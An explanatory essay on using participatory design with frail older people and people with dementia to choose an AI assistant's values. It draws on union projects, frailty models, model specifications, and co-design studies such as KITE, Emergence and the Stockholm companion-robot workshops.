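# Participatory design with frail users as a way to choose an AI assistant's values

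## What are participatory design, frailty and value alignment?

Participatory design is a way of developing technology in which its future users share in the decisions. Trade unions and researchers in Scandinavia developed it in the 1970s and 1980s for computers in factories and offices. Designers have since used it, often under the name "co-design", in hospitals, care homes and private homes, where some of the people they work with are physically frail or have dementia. Companies that build AI assistants face much the same question the unions raised about who decides how the machine should behave. AI researchers use the term "alignment target" for the preferences, values or rules that developers try to make a system follow. Participatory design is one possible way to choose that target, though it is far from clear that it works when some users cannot check what the assistant does.

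### A missed dose

In an invented case, an 83-year-old woman lives alone and takes several medicines, including an anticoagulant, which lowers her risk of a stroke. An AI assistant on a tablet keeps her schedule, reminds her, and receives a signal when she opens her pill box. Her daughter, who lives two hours away, bought the tablet and set it up. One evening the woman doesn't open the box. The assistant reminds her twice, and she answers only "yes, yes, later." It can do nothing more or send her daughter a message.

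A message might prevent a stroke, but it might also tell the daughter something her mother meant to keep to herself, and after a few such messages the daughter may begin to talk about a care home. The pill box sends the same signal whether the woman skipped the tablet on purpose, perhaps because of a nosebleed that morning, or no longer remembers what it is for.

### From union projects to health and care

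In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union began its own research into the computer systems that employers were bringing into its members' factories. Ehn's *Scandinavian Design* describes this project and gives an insider's account of two that followed it, DEMOS and UTOPIA. The Norwegian project started conventionally, with two researchers and two union officials studying planning systems while local unions served as reference groups. The union side found that it could not apply the findings to daily work, so the team had the local unions choose the problems and the researchers assist them. The best-known results were legal agreements, signed from 1974 onwards, that regulated the introduction of computer systems, gave workers access to information about them, and led to the election of "data shop stewards".

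DEMOS, a Swedish project that began in 1975, found that workers could take part in planning and still have little influence, a problem participatory design has faced ever since. At a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, the state railway wanted a planning system that split each repair into tiny steps, such as crawling into position or removing a cotter pin. Management gave the union seats on its project groups, but how the shop would plan its work was never on the agenda, and Ehn calls the union's chances of influence there "more or less illusory". The union then formed its own investigation group of 14 members, advised by outside researchers, and demanded a halt until the two sides had an agreement. Repair workers later drafted a different way of organising the work, in which everyone would learn every task. The technical specialist who reviewed their proposals made only minor adjustments.

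The UTOPIA project, which began in 1981, went further by having workers help design new technology. Graphic workers and researchers developed tools for laying out newspaper pages. They made no progress with data-flow diagrams, but once the team built mock-ups, the graphic workers could show their skill by laying out a page. Each side began to learn the other's trade, which Ehn calls mutual learning.

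Participatory design first dealt with care as a workplace. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) mentions nursing among the kinds of skilled work that automation had begun to reach. Patients and older people were included later, as users of the technology. In a recent example, Emergence, a British research network on robots for older people, especially those living with frailty, held workshops with older people and their carers. *Assistive Robotics for Healthy Aging* (Potter, 2026) reports that the network did so because few assistive robots are in everyday use after years of research and investment.

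As participatory design spread, participants lost bargaining power. The metalworkers had a union that could negotiate, and after 1977 Swedish employers had a legal duty to bargain before major changes, though they could still decide if talks failed. A frail woman at home has no union representative. In the United States, meanwhile, large companies had taken up participatory design mainly to make better office products at lower cost, and participants did not need to gain anything from it (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022, *Power to the People?*). *Participatory design* (2024), a review of 88 design articles, finds that the term now covers almost any project that engages stakeholders at some stage, with conflicting ideas of what it means.

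### Two reasons to involve users

Ehn distinguishes a political side of participatory design from a technical one. The political argument is that people have a right to shape what affects them. The technical argument is that users know things designers do not, so a system built with them will be better. In *Supporting Healthy Aging through the Scale-Up, Spread, and Sustainability of Assistive Technology* (2021), Carroll, Kobayashi and colleagues found the same two motives in 28 articles on designing assistive technology with older adults.

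Both arguments support holding the workshop, but they fail under different conditions. The argument from knowledge depends on results. If designers could learn just as much from a good nurse or a month of sensor data, it would give them no reason to invite the woman with the pill box. The results are also uneven. Carroll and colleagues say there is abundant evidence that assistive technology needs older adults' participation to be usable, but they also say participatory methods have a mixed record on whether people accept and adopt the product. Potter concedes that co-design is costly and does not guarantee success.

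The argument from rights holds whether or not participation improves the results. Suppose the woman has moderate dementia and cannot explain her own medication schedule. She can tell designers less about it, but she still has just as strong a claim to a say in who hears about her tablets. She may need help to exercise that claim. Carroll and colleagues observe that many projects with older adults cite the Scandinavian aim of democratisation but seldom build it into their work. Those projects therefore rely on the argument from knowledge, which is the weaker of the two for people with cognitive impairment.

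### What the clinical models of frailty measure

Frailty is a loss of physical reserve. An infection or a fall that a robust person would get over may put a frail person in hospital. Frailty becomes more common with age but is not inevitable, and Potter notes that the right treatment can reverse it to some extent.

Clinicians identify frailty in two main ways. Under the phenotype model, a person counts as frail if they have at least three of five signs: weight loss, exhaustion, low physical activity, slow walking and weakness. Under the accumulated-deficit model, clinicians count a person's deficits from a long list that includes diseases, disabilities and psychosocial factors, on the assumption that each one adds to the person's vulnerability. They often turn the count into an index by dividing it by the number of deficits they checked for, so 12 deficits out of 40 give a score of 0.30.

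Neither result is a good guide to a person's cognition. None of the five phenotype signs tests memory or reasoning. A deficit list may include cognitive problems, but a person with dementia and a person with heart failure, arthritis and poor hearing can both score 0.30. Frailty can affect cognition, as Potter points out, and many people have both frailty and cognitive impairment. Still, the 83-year-old woman in the medicine case could walk slowly, tire easily, have a weak grip, and follow a discussion of anticoagulants without difficulty. Another person her age might hike every weekend but forget the discussion within hours, so age alone doesn't show whether someone is frail or cognitively impaired.

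The models also leave out what a person cares about. Potter gives the example of weak grip strength. A clinician sees a deficit and prescribes exercises, but the person may mainly notice that they can't open a jar of their favourite food, and might welcome a robot, different packaging, or a meal delivery service. The measurement is the same whichever remedy the person would choose, so it does not show which one they would choose or why.

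Finally, judgement depends on the task, and a frailty score does not predict whether someone can make a particular judgement. For example, a woman may be able to say that she does not want her daughter phoned at night but be unable to tell whether the assistant's record of her doses is correct.

### Values, preferences, rules and feature requests

If designers ask a frail user directly, her answers will be of several kinds, and the differences matter when designers try to turn those answers into an AI assistant's behaviour.

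| Kind of statement | What it expresses | In the medicine case |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Something she holds important and would give as a reason | "I want to run my own life." |
| Preference | A ranking of one option above another | She would rather have a third reminder than a message to her daughter. |
| Rule | What the assistant should do in given circumstances | Message the daughter only after two missed doses, and tell the woman first. |
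| Feature request | A function the product should have | A button that postpones the reminder by an hour. |

A preference is the easiest of these to collect and the least informative. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a ranking records what someone chose but not why, so a choice made from conviction looks the same as one made under social pressure. The woman's wish that her daughter not get a message could have different reasons. If she wants privacy, the assistant should probably keep quiet about her sleep and her visitors as well. If she only wants to spare a daughter who works night shifts, a message at ten the next morning would do no harm. And if her daughter had been sitting beside her when she was asked, she might have agreed to every alert on offer.

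Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. On this view, someone who has never thought about missed-dose alerts has no existing preference about them for a questionnaire to uncover. She forms one when asked, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

Designers need to know more than a user's values. They can't tell from "I want to run my own life" what the assistant should do if the pill box is still shut at nine in the evening. A rule can specify that, but writing a good one takes facts the woman may not have, such as how dangerous it is to miss two doses of this drug. Feature requests can also mislead. The woman might have asked for the postpone button because she wants control, or only because she is annoyed when a reminder interrupts the television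 news.

### How values get into an assistant

Developers have three main ways to shape how an assistant treats such a case: ratings by people, written specifications and personal settings.

In training on human ratings, people compare pairs of responses and pick the better one. Developers then fit a model that gives each response a score, and train the assistant to produce responses that score highly. The usual assumption, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues examine, is that people choose the more valuable option with some noise. For two responses A and B with values U(A) and U(B), the chance that a rater picks A is

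P(A) = exp(β·U(A)) / [exp(β·U(A)) + exp(β·U(B))]

where β expresses how consistent raters are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they pick the better option almost every time. Suppose β is 1 and 73 raters in 100 prefer "remind her again" to "message the daughter". The formula then puts the first response about one unit above the second. It has no place for the reasons. If the other 27 raters had all seen a parent suffer a stroke, their disagreement would enter the calculation as noise. And nothing in the procedure requires that any of the hundred be old, frail or dependent on an anticoagulant.

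A model specification is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that nobody outside the company can override, and many defaults that users and the developers who build products on its models can change. A "chain of command" ranks instructions from OpenAI, these developers and users. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which the company reorganised the text in October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

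Those values conflict on the evening of the missed dose. Human agency, which the company explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, favours leaving the decision with the woman. Harm minimization and care favour sending the message. The chain of command helps when a developer and a user disagree, but ranking those parties does not by itself settle a dispute between a mother who talks to the assistant and a daughter who set it up.

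Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its specification a constitution and published a new one in January 2026. An earlier version listed separate principles, while the new one explains why Anthropic wants the behaviour it describes. In training, Claude uses the constitution to write example conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic trains later models on the results. The company warns that Claude does not always behave as intended.

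Personal settings come last and are the most specific to one household. They include custom instructions, which a user types in, and memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI treats both as product features, separate from the specification. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised specification also explains how memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. A setting such as "never contact my daughter about medicines" might settle the matter, provided the woman knows the setting exists and she, not her daughter, filled it in.

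In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) separate the technical problem of alignment, how to make a system follow a target, from the normative problem, what the target should be. They argue that training on ratings and training on a constitution both belong to the technical problem, since either technique works equally well whether experts or the public choose the target. Reasonable people disagree about the right target and nobody can prove an answer, so the normative problem soon becomes a question of who may choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose standards that fit the assistant's role and that everyone with a stake in it has negotiated.

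Steingrüber and Baum consider two arguments for letting affected people choose an AI's values, similar to Ehn's two arguments for participatory design. The first is that people may know best what is good for them, and the second is that values imposed by others may be an illegitimate use of power over them. They object to the first that experts might gather the same knowledge by other means, and that people sometimes vote against their own interests. On the second, they say it has yet to be shown that an assistant's alignment coerces its users. That doubt has some force for an office worker who can switch to another product, but less for a woman whose daughter chose the device and who does not know how to turn off the alerts. Steingrüber and Baum end up favouring mixtures of expert judgement and public input.

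### Degrees of participation

People can be invited to take part without gaining any power over the outcome. The standard tool for describing this difference comes from American city planning. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) drew on federal urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes and ranked participation on eight rungs by how much power citizens had over the result.

Arnstein calls the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, nonparticipation because officials set out to "educate" or "cure" the participants. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are tokenism because people may hear, speak and even advise, but the officials keep the right to decide. Citizen power begins at the sixth rung, partnership, where citizens can negotiate, and continues through delegated power to citizen control.

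In one of Arnstein's examples, survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds for their children. Most of the mothers had answered without knowing their options, and assumed that a modest request stood the best chance. Arnstein suggests that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free prepaid health insurance was possible. The surveys recorded their answers accurately enough, but the people who wrote the questions had already decided which options the mothers could choose from.

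Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder simplifies. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a uniform group, real programmes might need 150 rungs, and the diagram leaves out the obstacles to climbing it, including paternalism among the powerful and a lack of organisation and knowledge among the powerless. Researchers still apply the ladder to AI, and one analysis that Elmqvist and colleagues cite places most participatory AI work on the lower rungs.

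A coarser scale of tokenism, consultation and shared decision is often enough for a design project. It also rates consultation higher than Arnstein did; she considered it a sham unless other forms of participation came with it. Suppose the maker of the medicine assistant invites twelve frail people to discuss missed-dose alerts. If the company has already fixed the alert rule and wants photographs for its website, that is tokenism. If the team changes the waiting time from one hour to four because of what it heard, but keeps the final decision, that is consultation. In a shared decision, the twelve have a vote or a veto, and the company cannot release the alert until they agree.

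## How do designers find out what frail people value?

Designers usually get people talking about an ordinary day, show them something to react to, and then work out their values from what they said and did. They seldom begin by asking people what they value. In most projects, the team recruits participants and gets their consent, prompts a discussion, decides which problems matter most, tries out some designs, and checks its conclusions.

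Designers often find out what frail people value by talking with them. In *Methods for co‐designing health innovations with older adults*, Blouin Gagnon, Turcotte and colleagues (2025) found 33 activities in 13 articles. Discussions and individual interviews were the most common and appeared at every stage, though some teams had older people take photographs, build models or lead the researchers on a walk. Blouin Gagnon and colleagues want researchers to report in more detail what older people did. The Emergence workshops on robots for older people are unusually well documented.

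### Finding participants

Many people who meet a clinical definition of frailty don't think of themselves as frail and dislike the word, so the Emergence team never used it with participants. The team recruited through independent-living housing schemes because health services would have reached only people with an official diagnosis. It accepted anyone aged 55 or over, the minimum age at one of the schemes. The team reasoned that residents who were not frail would almost certainly have friends or neighbours who were. Relatives and carers were also welcome, especially if they could help someone attend.

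This was tactful, but it left a gap in the data. Twenty older people aged 55 to 96 took part, and Potter does not report how many were frail, so readers cannot separate what the frail participants valued from what the fitter ones did. All described themselves as White British. They had volunteered, so they may have been keener on robots than other older people, and they were well enough to attend. People with severe frailty or dementia had no direct part in the workshops.

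The practical arrangements also affected who could come. The team met in a residents' lounge at one site and in university rooms at the other two, chose convenient times, provided refreshments and gave each participant a shopping voucher worth about $30. But each workshop lasted around four hours with breaks. Frail people often tire easily, so sessions this long are likely to put off some of the people the network most wanted to hear from. Shorter visits to people's homes would reach more of them, but without the group discussion.

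### Consent that continues

Emergence participants signed a consent form before the workshop. A signature gives less protection to someone with a poor memory, who may have forgotten by the third meeting what they agreed to. Process consent deals with this by checking again each time that the person still agrees. Lord, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Co-designing complex interventions with people living with dementia and their supporters*, studied how people experienced helping to design two dementia care programmes. They gave people 72 hours to consider an information sheet, obtained written consent, and trained researchers to review that consent whenever they collected more data.

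In a workshop, reviewing consent can be quite informal. The facilitator explains again what the meeting is for, asks whether the person is happy to go on, and watches for signs that they are not. Someone who turns away from the table, goes quiet or keeps asking when the taxi is coming may be withdrawing consent, even if they have signed a consent form.

Consent is harder to judge when people join as a group. Lindsay (2011), in *Engaging older adults and people with dementia*, recruited partly through dementia support groups in the north-east of England. The team did not want to divide groups that mattered so much to their members, so it worked only with groups in which everyone agreed to take part. A member with doubts might have agreed so that the others could take part, which is another reason to ask each person again later.

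### The Emergence workshops

Each of the three sites held two workshops. The first was about daily life and used personas, which are descriptions of invented people. The team based its ten personas on its earlier research and an existing set of personas of older people. Some were on the edge of frailty but managing, some were vulnerable or mildly frail, and some were moderately to severely frail. Health and care professionals and people with experience of frailty checked that the personas were realistic and inoffensively worded.

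Each group of three or four participants received two personas and three of six daily episodes: getting up, meals, household chores, going out, socialising and pastimes, and bedtime. The group discussed what the personas would find difficult in each episode and what might make it easier. Facilitators wrote notes on a whiteboard where participants could see and correct them, and an illustrator drew scenes from the conversations.

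The groups then tried to agree on how often each difficulty occurs, how many people face it, and how much it affects their ability to get by. Suppose a group decides that forgetting an evening tablet happens weekly to some people and affects them a lot, while being unable to reach a high window happens monthly to most people and affects them little. The group can't rank the two until someone decides how much each rating should count. Potter gives neither the ratings nor a rule for combining them. The estimate of how many people face a difficulty is also limited by what participants know about other people's lives.

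A more basic limitation is that these ratings rank difficulties, and people can hold values that cause them no difficulty. The woman with the pill box may have no trouble at bedtime. Her objection to her daughter knowing about her tablets would come up only once somebody proposed a device that could tell her daughter.

The second workshop, attended by 17 older people, gave participants proposals of this kind. It took place about two weeks after the first, or on the same day at one site. Two researchers had quickly reviewed the first round and chosen six imaginary robots, which the illustrator drew. They included Foodee, a cooking and diet adviser, EasyUp, which helped people move about, and Toilittle, a discreet toileting robot. The team didn't plan to build the robots, but used them to bring out worries that might otherwise stay hidden. Facilitators asked whether participants would like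 to have each robot, and why. If at least one person in the group said yes, the facilitators also asked about its appearance, control, performance, fit with the home, and any concerns. They treated favourable comments as requirements for a future design and unfavourable ones as constraints.

In discussions of daily life, participants mentioned physical problems most often, such as difficulty cleaning windows, washing, climbing stairs and getting on buses. They mentioned psychological difficulties almost as often, including loneliness, a lack of purpose, and fear of falling or of answering the door. They also had trouble remembering appointments and medicines, and some suggested technology that could detect whether a person had taken their medication.

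Concerns about technology, nearly all of them about robots, formed the largest category in the second part of the analysis. Safety came up most often. Participants also worried about surveillance, cost, stigma and the loss of human carers, and some expected a robot to need more care than it provided. One participant asked, "Can you tell it to stop?" Others asked who would decide how much exercise a robot should urge its owner to do. Participants also thought a robot should be able to explain what it was doing.

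That category is large partly because facilitators had asked for concerns. Potter also did not try to reconcile contradictory opinions. A designer could therefore learn from the workshops that older people want a device to notice a missed dose and that they fear being watched, but not how to choose between the two when someone misses a dose.

### Talking about somebody else

Personas let people discuss incontinence or loneliness without admitting to either. In Emergence, they may also have helped participants open up about themselves. The researchers were surprised at how readily participants put the personas aside and talked about their own anxiety and isolation.

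Lindsay had more mixed results with asking participants to talk about other people instead of themselves. Many people with dementia preferred to describe a friend's problems. They said they were "doing OK" and would never use the device, though the friend might. Lindsay later showed older people without cognitive impairment short films about fictional characters. A film about transport, with one character who travelled easily and one who did not, led to a lively discussion. But participants would not discuss relatives who abuse an older person's trust, even through a character. Lindsay thought this was partly because less time was spent with these groups, which suggests that participants still need to trust the facilitator when they discuss fictional characters.

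Personas can also make it unclear whose opinion the team has recorded. Suppose a group says that a severely frail persona's son should get an alert whenever she leaves her bed at night. The speakers may want this for themselves one day, they may be thinking as the children of frail parents, or they may believe it is right for someone frailer than they are. The transcript would look the same in each case. The risk was greatest for the frailest personas. The Emergence team used these partly to make up for the absence of severely frail participants, so healthier people were in effect answering on their behalf.

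The researchers reduced this problem in the second workshop by asking participants whether they would want each robot themselves. A team that uses personas could ask every question twice, once about the persona and once about the participant, and record the answers separately.

### Adapting the method for dementia

Personas can be hard to use for someone with dementia, who has to keep an invented person's life in mind while imagining a device that doesn't exist. Lindsay, Jackson and colleagues (2012) therefore begin with broad discussion and then move on to designs for particular individuals, which demand less abstract thought.

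Objects can help frail people explain what they value, provided the objects are realistic enough. *Involvement of People With Dementia in the Development of Technology-Based Interventions* (Rai, Cavalcanti Barroso and colleagues, 2020) describes one study in which some participants found paper mock-ups hard to comment on, and another in which people discussing a possible GPS device would have preferred a working one. When no working device exists, designers can use the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person uses what appears to be a finished product while a hidden researcher operates it. The method involves some deception, but two people with dementia who advised on the review saw no ethical objection to it.

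Meetings also need a different pace. Lindsay's sessions lasted about an hour, and the later ones took place roughly every three weeks. The same facilitator led them and began each with a recap in the participants' own words. Lord and colleagues report that people with dementia struggled with large groups and large amounts of information. Carers can supply a missing word, but they also tend to take over. Lindsay would let a carer finish and then ask the person with dementia the same question. The person usually agreed and occasionally raised something new. Such agreement is weak evidence, since the person has just heard the answer their carer prefers.

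When people say little, designers have to learn from what they do. In one study that Rai and colleagues reviewed, care home residents with dementia tried a virtual reality forest. Most spoke well of it afterwards, but the researchers also recorded more fear and anxiety, which interviews alone might have missed. In *Designed with DeMEntia*, Winton and Rodgers (2022) gave people cameras and asked them to photograph what they liked. The idea came from a participant who had complained that nobody would give him a camera now. In *Care and Design*, Foley, Pantidi and McCarthy (2019) studied advanced dementia through ethnography, in which researchers spend time in a setting and observe its daily life.

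Gestures are hard to interpret. A man who pushes a tablet computer away may dislike the device, or he may be in pain or hungry. A designer who records that the man "values autonomy" is inferring far more than the gesture supports.

### KITE and safe walking

The fullest example of these adaptations is KITE (Keeping In Touch Everyday), a Newcastle project about safe walking, which means going out and coming back without alarming anyone. Lindsay developed the method and led the meetings. Existing products were designed to detect people with dementia leaving a building or to find them afterwards. The KITE team wanted to help people with mild dementia keep going out. It asked them about "getting out and about" because "wandering" sounded insulting.

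Robinson, Brittain and colleagues (2009), in *Keeping In Touch Everyday (KITE) project*, describe a design process with three stages. First, ten people with dementia and 11 carers took part in five focus groups. Next, 22 participants attended five workshops. Finally, two people with dementia and one carer had four meetings to develop prototypes. Lindsay's thesis instead reports four focus groups and four workshops.

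In the focus groups, people with dementia and carers had conflicting wishes. Those with mild dementia wanted reassurance and, above all, help in finding their own way home. Carers, several of whom had looked after someone with severe dementia, wanted to be able to locate the person, and one suggested an implant. Some people with dementia objected to the whole idea. Maureen said that carrying an identity card would make her feel she had lost her freedom, and Alex did not want anyone to know where he was.

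The team brought objects to the workshops, including an iPod nano, a smartphone, a satellite navigation device, a piece of digital jewellery, a fall alarm and a tracking bracelet made for people with dementia. Participants liked the iPod, which the designers had expected them to dismiss as something for the young. The fall alarm and the bracelet upset them. Participants used the name "NHS Aesthetic" for the white plastic box with a red button that frail people often receive, and they did not want to be seen with one.

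In the final stage the team worked with Alice, who lived alone, and with John, a keen runner, and his wife Mary. The designers drew storyboards of their days, and Alice, John and Mary filled in the thought bubbles. When the designers suggested putting a tracker in Alice's walking stick, she refused but could not say why. Eventually she explained that she hated the stick and had hoped for something she could show her friends. The team built her tracker into a leather notebook with her initials on it. John was not worried about his own safety but wanted Mary to know that he was all right. The team built his tracker into an armband that resembled a runner's music player. Both prototypes continuously reported their position and had a panic button that called a phone.

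On a test run, John found the armband more comfortable than he had expected. Alice liked the notebook, but it did not fit in her bag. The team judged the method by such comments, the meeting transcripts and the devices. They did not measure whether anyone went out more or got lost less often.

Participants said surprisingly little about privacy in the later stages. Lindsay suggests that people found it hard to discuss something as abstract as ethics, which the team could not represent with a physical object, and that many saw no reason to hide their location from a husband, wife or daughter. Both explanations are plausible, but the choice of participants probably mattered too. Maureen and Alex belonged to a group that took no part in the workshops, and the team chose people for the final stage partly because they were enthusiastic. The people who had spoken most strongly against being tracked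 were no longer involved when the team designed the trackers.

### Checking the interpretation

Emergence participants could correct the notes on the whiteboard during the workshop, but not the analysis. Two researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes, and the team was unable to bring participants back to see the themes. The team's account of what older people care about is therefore the researchers' interpretation of what participants said.

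KITE went further by starting each meeting with a review of the last one and letting participants criticise or veto the team's decisions. Lindsay still concluded that the analysis had disempowered them, because the team had searched the transcripts for unstated needs and based design decisions on them. The team had assumed that participants could not state all their needs. In a later method, Lindsay analysed less and gave developers the participants' own words alongside the requirements.

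Lord and colleagues offered participants their interview transcripts to review, but nobody accepted. The researchers did include a member of the public among the four people who coded the data. Some projects go further and make people with dementia co-researchers. *We do this together* found this feasible over a long period, though it requires particular skills from both the people with dementia and the researchers working with them.

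Showing people a prototype may be the most practical check, because they can reject an object more easily than a theme in a report. Alice had little to say about how an alarm should respond until she had the notebook in front of her. Then she explained that the alarm should confirm that it was switched on, that it had sent her signal and that help was coming. People may still hold back criticism out of politeness, but Lindsay found that participants criticised prototypes more freely once the facilitator had played down the work that went into them.

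### Does involvement make the technology better?

Rai and colleagues looked for studies published between 2000 and 2019 in which people with dementia helped to develop technology, and found 21 of adequate quality. In 18 of them, the people with dementia took part in only one phase. None of the studies involved them once the technology went into regular use. In 17, carers or professionals also took part, so it is hard to tell whose contributions affected the result.

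The reviewers associate user involvement with more useful technology, better uptake and a greater willingness to use it. They report benefits for participants, such as the satisfaction of learning a new skill, and no study reported any distress. In response to feedback, one team changed a robot's appearance and made it more sociable.

All of this shows association at most. Fourteen of the studies were purely qualitative, and the people praising involvement were usually the researchers who had organised it. The reviewers also excluded projects with no meaningful involvement, so they had no comparison group. The one controlled trial they included tested a finished assistive system and found no significant effect, but it could not have shown whether involving people had improved the design. To test that, researchers would have to give several teams the same brief, randomly assign only some of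 them to work with people with dementia, and compare the products in use. The changes to the robot show that designers can change a design in response to a participant's remark, but the review does not establish whether the changed design is better.

### From a remark to a value

After collecting remarks, a team still has to interpret them. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning propose three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat during a project. In the conceptual investigation, designers ask whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. In the empirical investigation, they study how people understand and experience the technology. In the technical investigation, they examine how much a particular mechanism supports or undermines a value.

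KITE did not use this procedure, but Alice's walking stick shows how it might work. Alice said she hated the stick. She might have hated it because it was uncomfortable, because it was ugly, or because it showed everyone that she was unsteady. If the problem was comfort, a better handle would have helped. If she minded people seeing that she was unsteady, she would probably refuse a pendant alarm too, and accept a device that she was happy for friends to see. The designers could then write down a provisional value, such as being seen as a capable person, and build something to test it. Her pleasure in the notebook supports that reading but does not prove it.

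Designers disagree about whether to start with a list of values or discover them in people's lives. One option is to begin with a list, such as welfare, privacy and autonomy, and ask how the technology affects each. Le Dantec and colleagues (2009) argue in *Values as lived experience* that value-sensitive design relies on classifications of values, gives too little guidance on empirical tools, and orders the process in a way that can make designers less sensitive to values. They want more room for discovering values in people's own lives. Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design*, however, advises designers that they can begin with a value, a technology or a context of use.

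KITE gives some support to each side. No standard list would have contained Alice's feelings about her stick, and a team working through one might have filed John's tracker under "safety" and never learned that he wanted it for Mary's peace of mind. But a list that included privacy would have prompted the team to raise it when the participants did not. It seems sensible to start with fieldwork and use a list later to check for values nobody has mentioned.

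*Reconceptualizing the Notion of Values in Design Talk* questions an assumption behind both approaches, that people carry values inside them and will report them if asked. It analyses interviews in which designers talked about their values, and looks at what the designers used their answers to do in the conversation. Frail people may do something similar. If the woman with the pill box tells a friendly researcher that she wants to run her own life, she may be stating a value or making it clear that she can still cope. Her statement would be stronger evidence that she values independence if she also turned off the messages to her daughter when someone showed her how.

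## What have older people asked for when co-designing conversational AI?

Older people who have helped design conversational AI have mostly asked for a good listener that remembers what they tell it, keeps it private and leaves them in control. They have rarely had to choose between these wishes when two conflict. Their requests depended on whether they were imagining a system or had just used one. Most of the participants were fit enough to travel to a university or manage a long video call.

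### The Stockholm workshops

In March 2023, researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm held four two-hour workshops with 28 older people about a companion robot called Furhat, a talking head with a projected face. Its replies came from GPT-3.5, a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and Skantze, 2024) reports what the participants asked for.

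Each group of six to eight people watched a researcher talk to the robot for two minutes, then spent about an hour discussing six scenes from daily life. In one scene a woman comes home after a family visit. In others she sits alone looking sad, hears bad news on the phone, or plays cards with friends while the robot stands on the table. The researchers asked participants what they would like the robot to say, and also asked them about memory, privacy and loneliness.

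Participants did not talk to the robot themselves until the discussion was over. The researchers feared that its faults would limit what people asked for, and they wanted to fit the robot to people's wishes. For the same reason, they said yes whenever someone asked whether the robot could do something.

This kept the discussion open, but it meant participants were designing a robot with no limitations. Someone who believes the robot can follow a card game and talk about it the next day has no reason to ask how often its account would be wrong. Participants also couldn't judge how long the robot took to answer, how well it understood them, or what it was like to confide in it.

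They wanted the robot to ask follow-up questions, so that a worried person could talk things through. They also wanted it to remember their relatives' names and ages, remind them of the day's appointments, tell them the weather and the news, and help lonely people get in touch with others. Several people found the voice in the demonstration insensitive, so they wanted the robot to sound happy or sad when appropriate.

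### Wishes that conflict

The card game scene produced the clearest conflict. "When I have my friends at home, I think it should be quiet," one man said. But he and another man in his group still wanted the robot to listen, so that its owner could talk about the evening afterwards and perhaps vent some jealousy. Elsewhere in the workshops, people feared that a device would make you "censor yourself all the time", and one man wanted to be able to tell it, "Forget it, delete it." Only the owner would have that command, and the friends at the card table might not even know that the robot was listening. The researchers' question about this scene was whether participants worried about their own privacy.

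Some of the safeguards participants wanted would require more personal data. For example, they wanted the robot to recognise who was speaking, so that one resident of a retirement home could not ask it what another had said. This would require storing data about each person's face or voice. Irfan and colleagues recommend such recognition, though they note that face recognition works less well on older people. Participants also wanted up-to-date news, which requires an internet connection, but worried that a connected robot could be hacked.

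Irfan and colleagues suggest technical remedies, such as anonymising data before it leaves the robot. These would protect the owner from outsiders, but they do not settle whether the robot should listen to the friends. To find out, the researchers would have had to make participants choose between a robot that could discuss the evening and one that had recorded nothing. The woman with the pill box could face a similar choice. She might want her assistant to remember that she skipped a tablet because of a nosebleed, but want no trace of that conversation on the device when her daughter next picks it up.

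### A robot for somebody older

Most participants doubted that the robot could make anyone less lonely, and one dismissed it as "a plastic thing". But they could imagine it helping people with dementia or people in their nineties, such as their own parents. One man thought of his 94-year-old mother, who gets much of her company from television. Others said that people who live alone and rarely speak can lose their voice, and that a robot might get them to talk or sing.

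The 28 participants were 66 to 86 years old, and 22 of them lived with a partner. Irfan and colleagues describe them as healthy and warn that the findings may not apply to people over 86 or people with cognitive impairment. Their summary of what older adults expect still includes strengthening the communication skills of people over 90 and helping people with dementia maintain cognitive skills. No participant belonged to either group, so these expectations reflect what healthier, mostly younger people thought others needed.

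The participants also had lower standards for those others. For themselves, they wanted a companion that could discuss a television programme with some intellectual content, and one man thought people would expect it to be as good as a human. But when they discussed a very old person living alone, another man said he almost thought "it does not matter what (the robot) says", as long as somebody keeps up a conversation. A developer who took that remark as a requirement would give worse conversation to the people least able to complain about it. The remark is a poor guide even to people of 92, many of whom have no cognitive impairment.

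Louis Neven described a similar reaction in his 2010 paper *"But obviously not for me"*. Older people who tested a health robot in a laboratory said it would suit someone old, lonely and in need of care, but they did not see themselves that way. Neven's participants had tried their robot, while those in Stockholm had only watched a demonstration, so unfamiliarity probably does not fully explain the reaction.

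People who say a robot is not for them may be right, or they may be refusing to be seen as the kind of person it seems to be made for, as Alice did with her walking stick in the KITE project. If they are right, designers should ask people who do need the robot, but if they dislike what it implies about them, designers should change its image. Recruiting people with the relevant condition would not be enough, since many of Lindsay's participants with dementia also said that a device would suit a friend better.

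### Seven minutes with the robot

After the discussion, each of the 28 participants talked to the robot alone for about seven minutes. In *Between reality and delusion*, Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues (2025) analyse these conversations and some that six other older people had with an earlier version in autumn 2022.

The robot treated a pause of 1.2 seconds as the end of a person's turn, so it interrupted the six participants an average of 14 times each. Many of their pauses were longer than that, partly because they were searching for words in English, the language the robot spoke. The robot gave one man the same reply about swimming in the sea 12 times in a row, ending with the same question. He reworded or changed his answer each time and never asked for help. Someone so accommodating may put up with a faulty assistant for a long time before anyone finds out.

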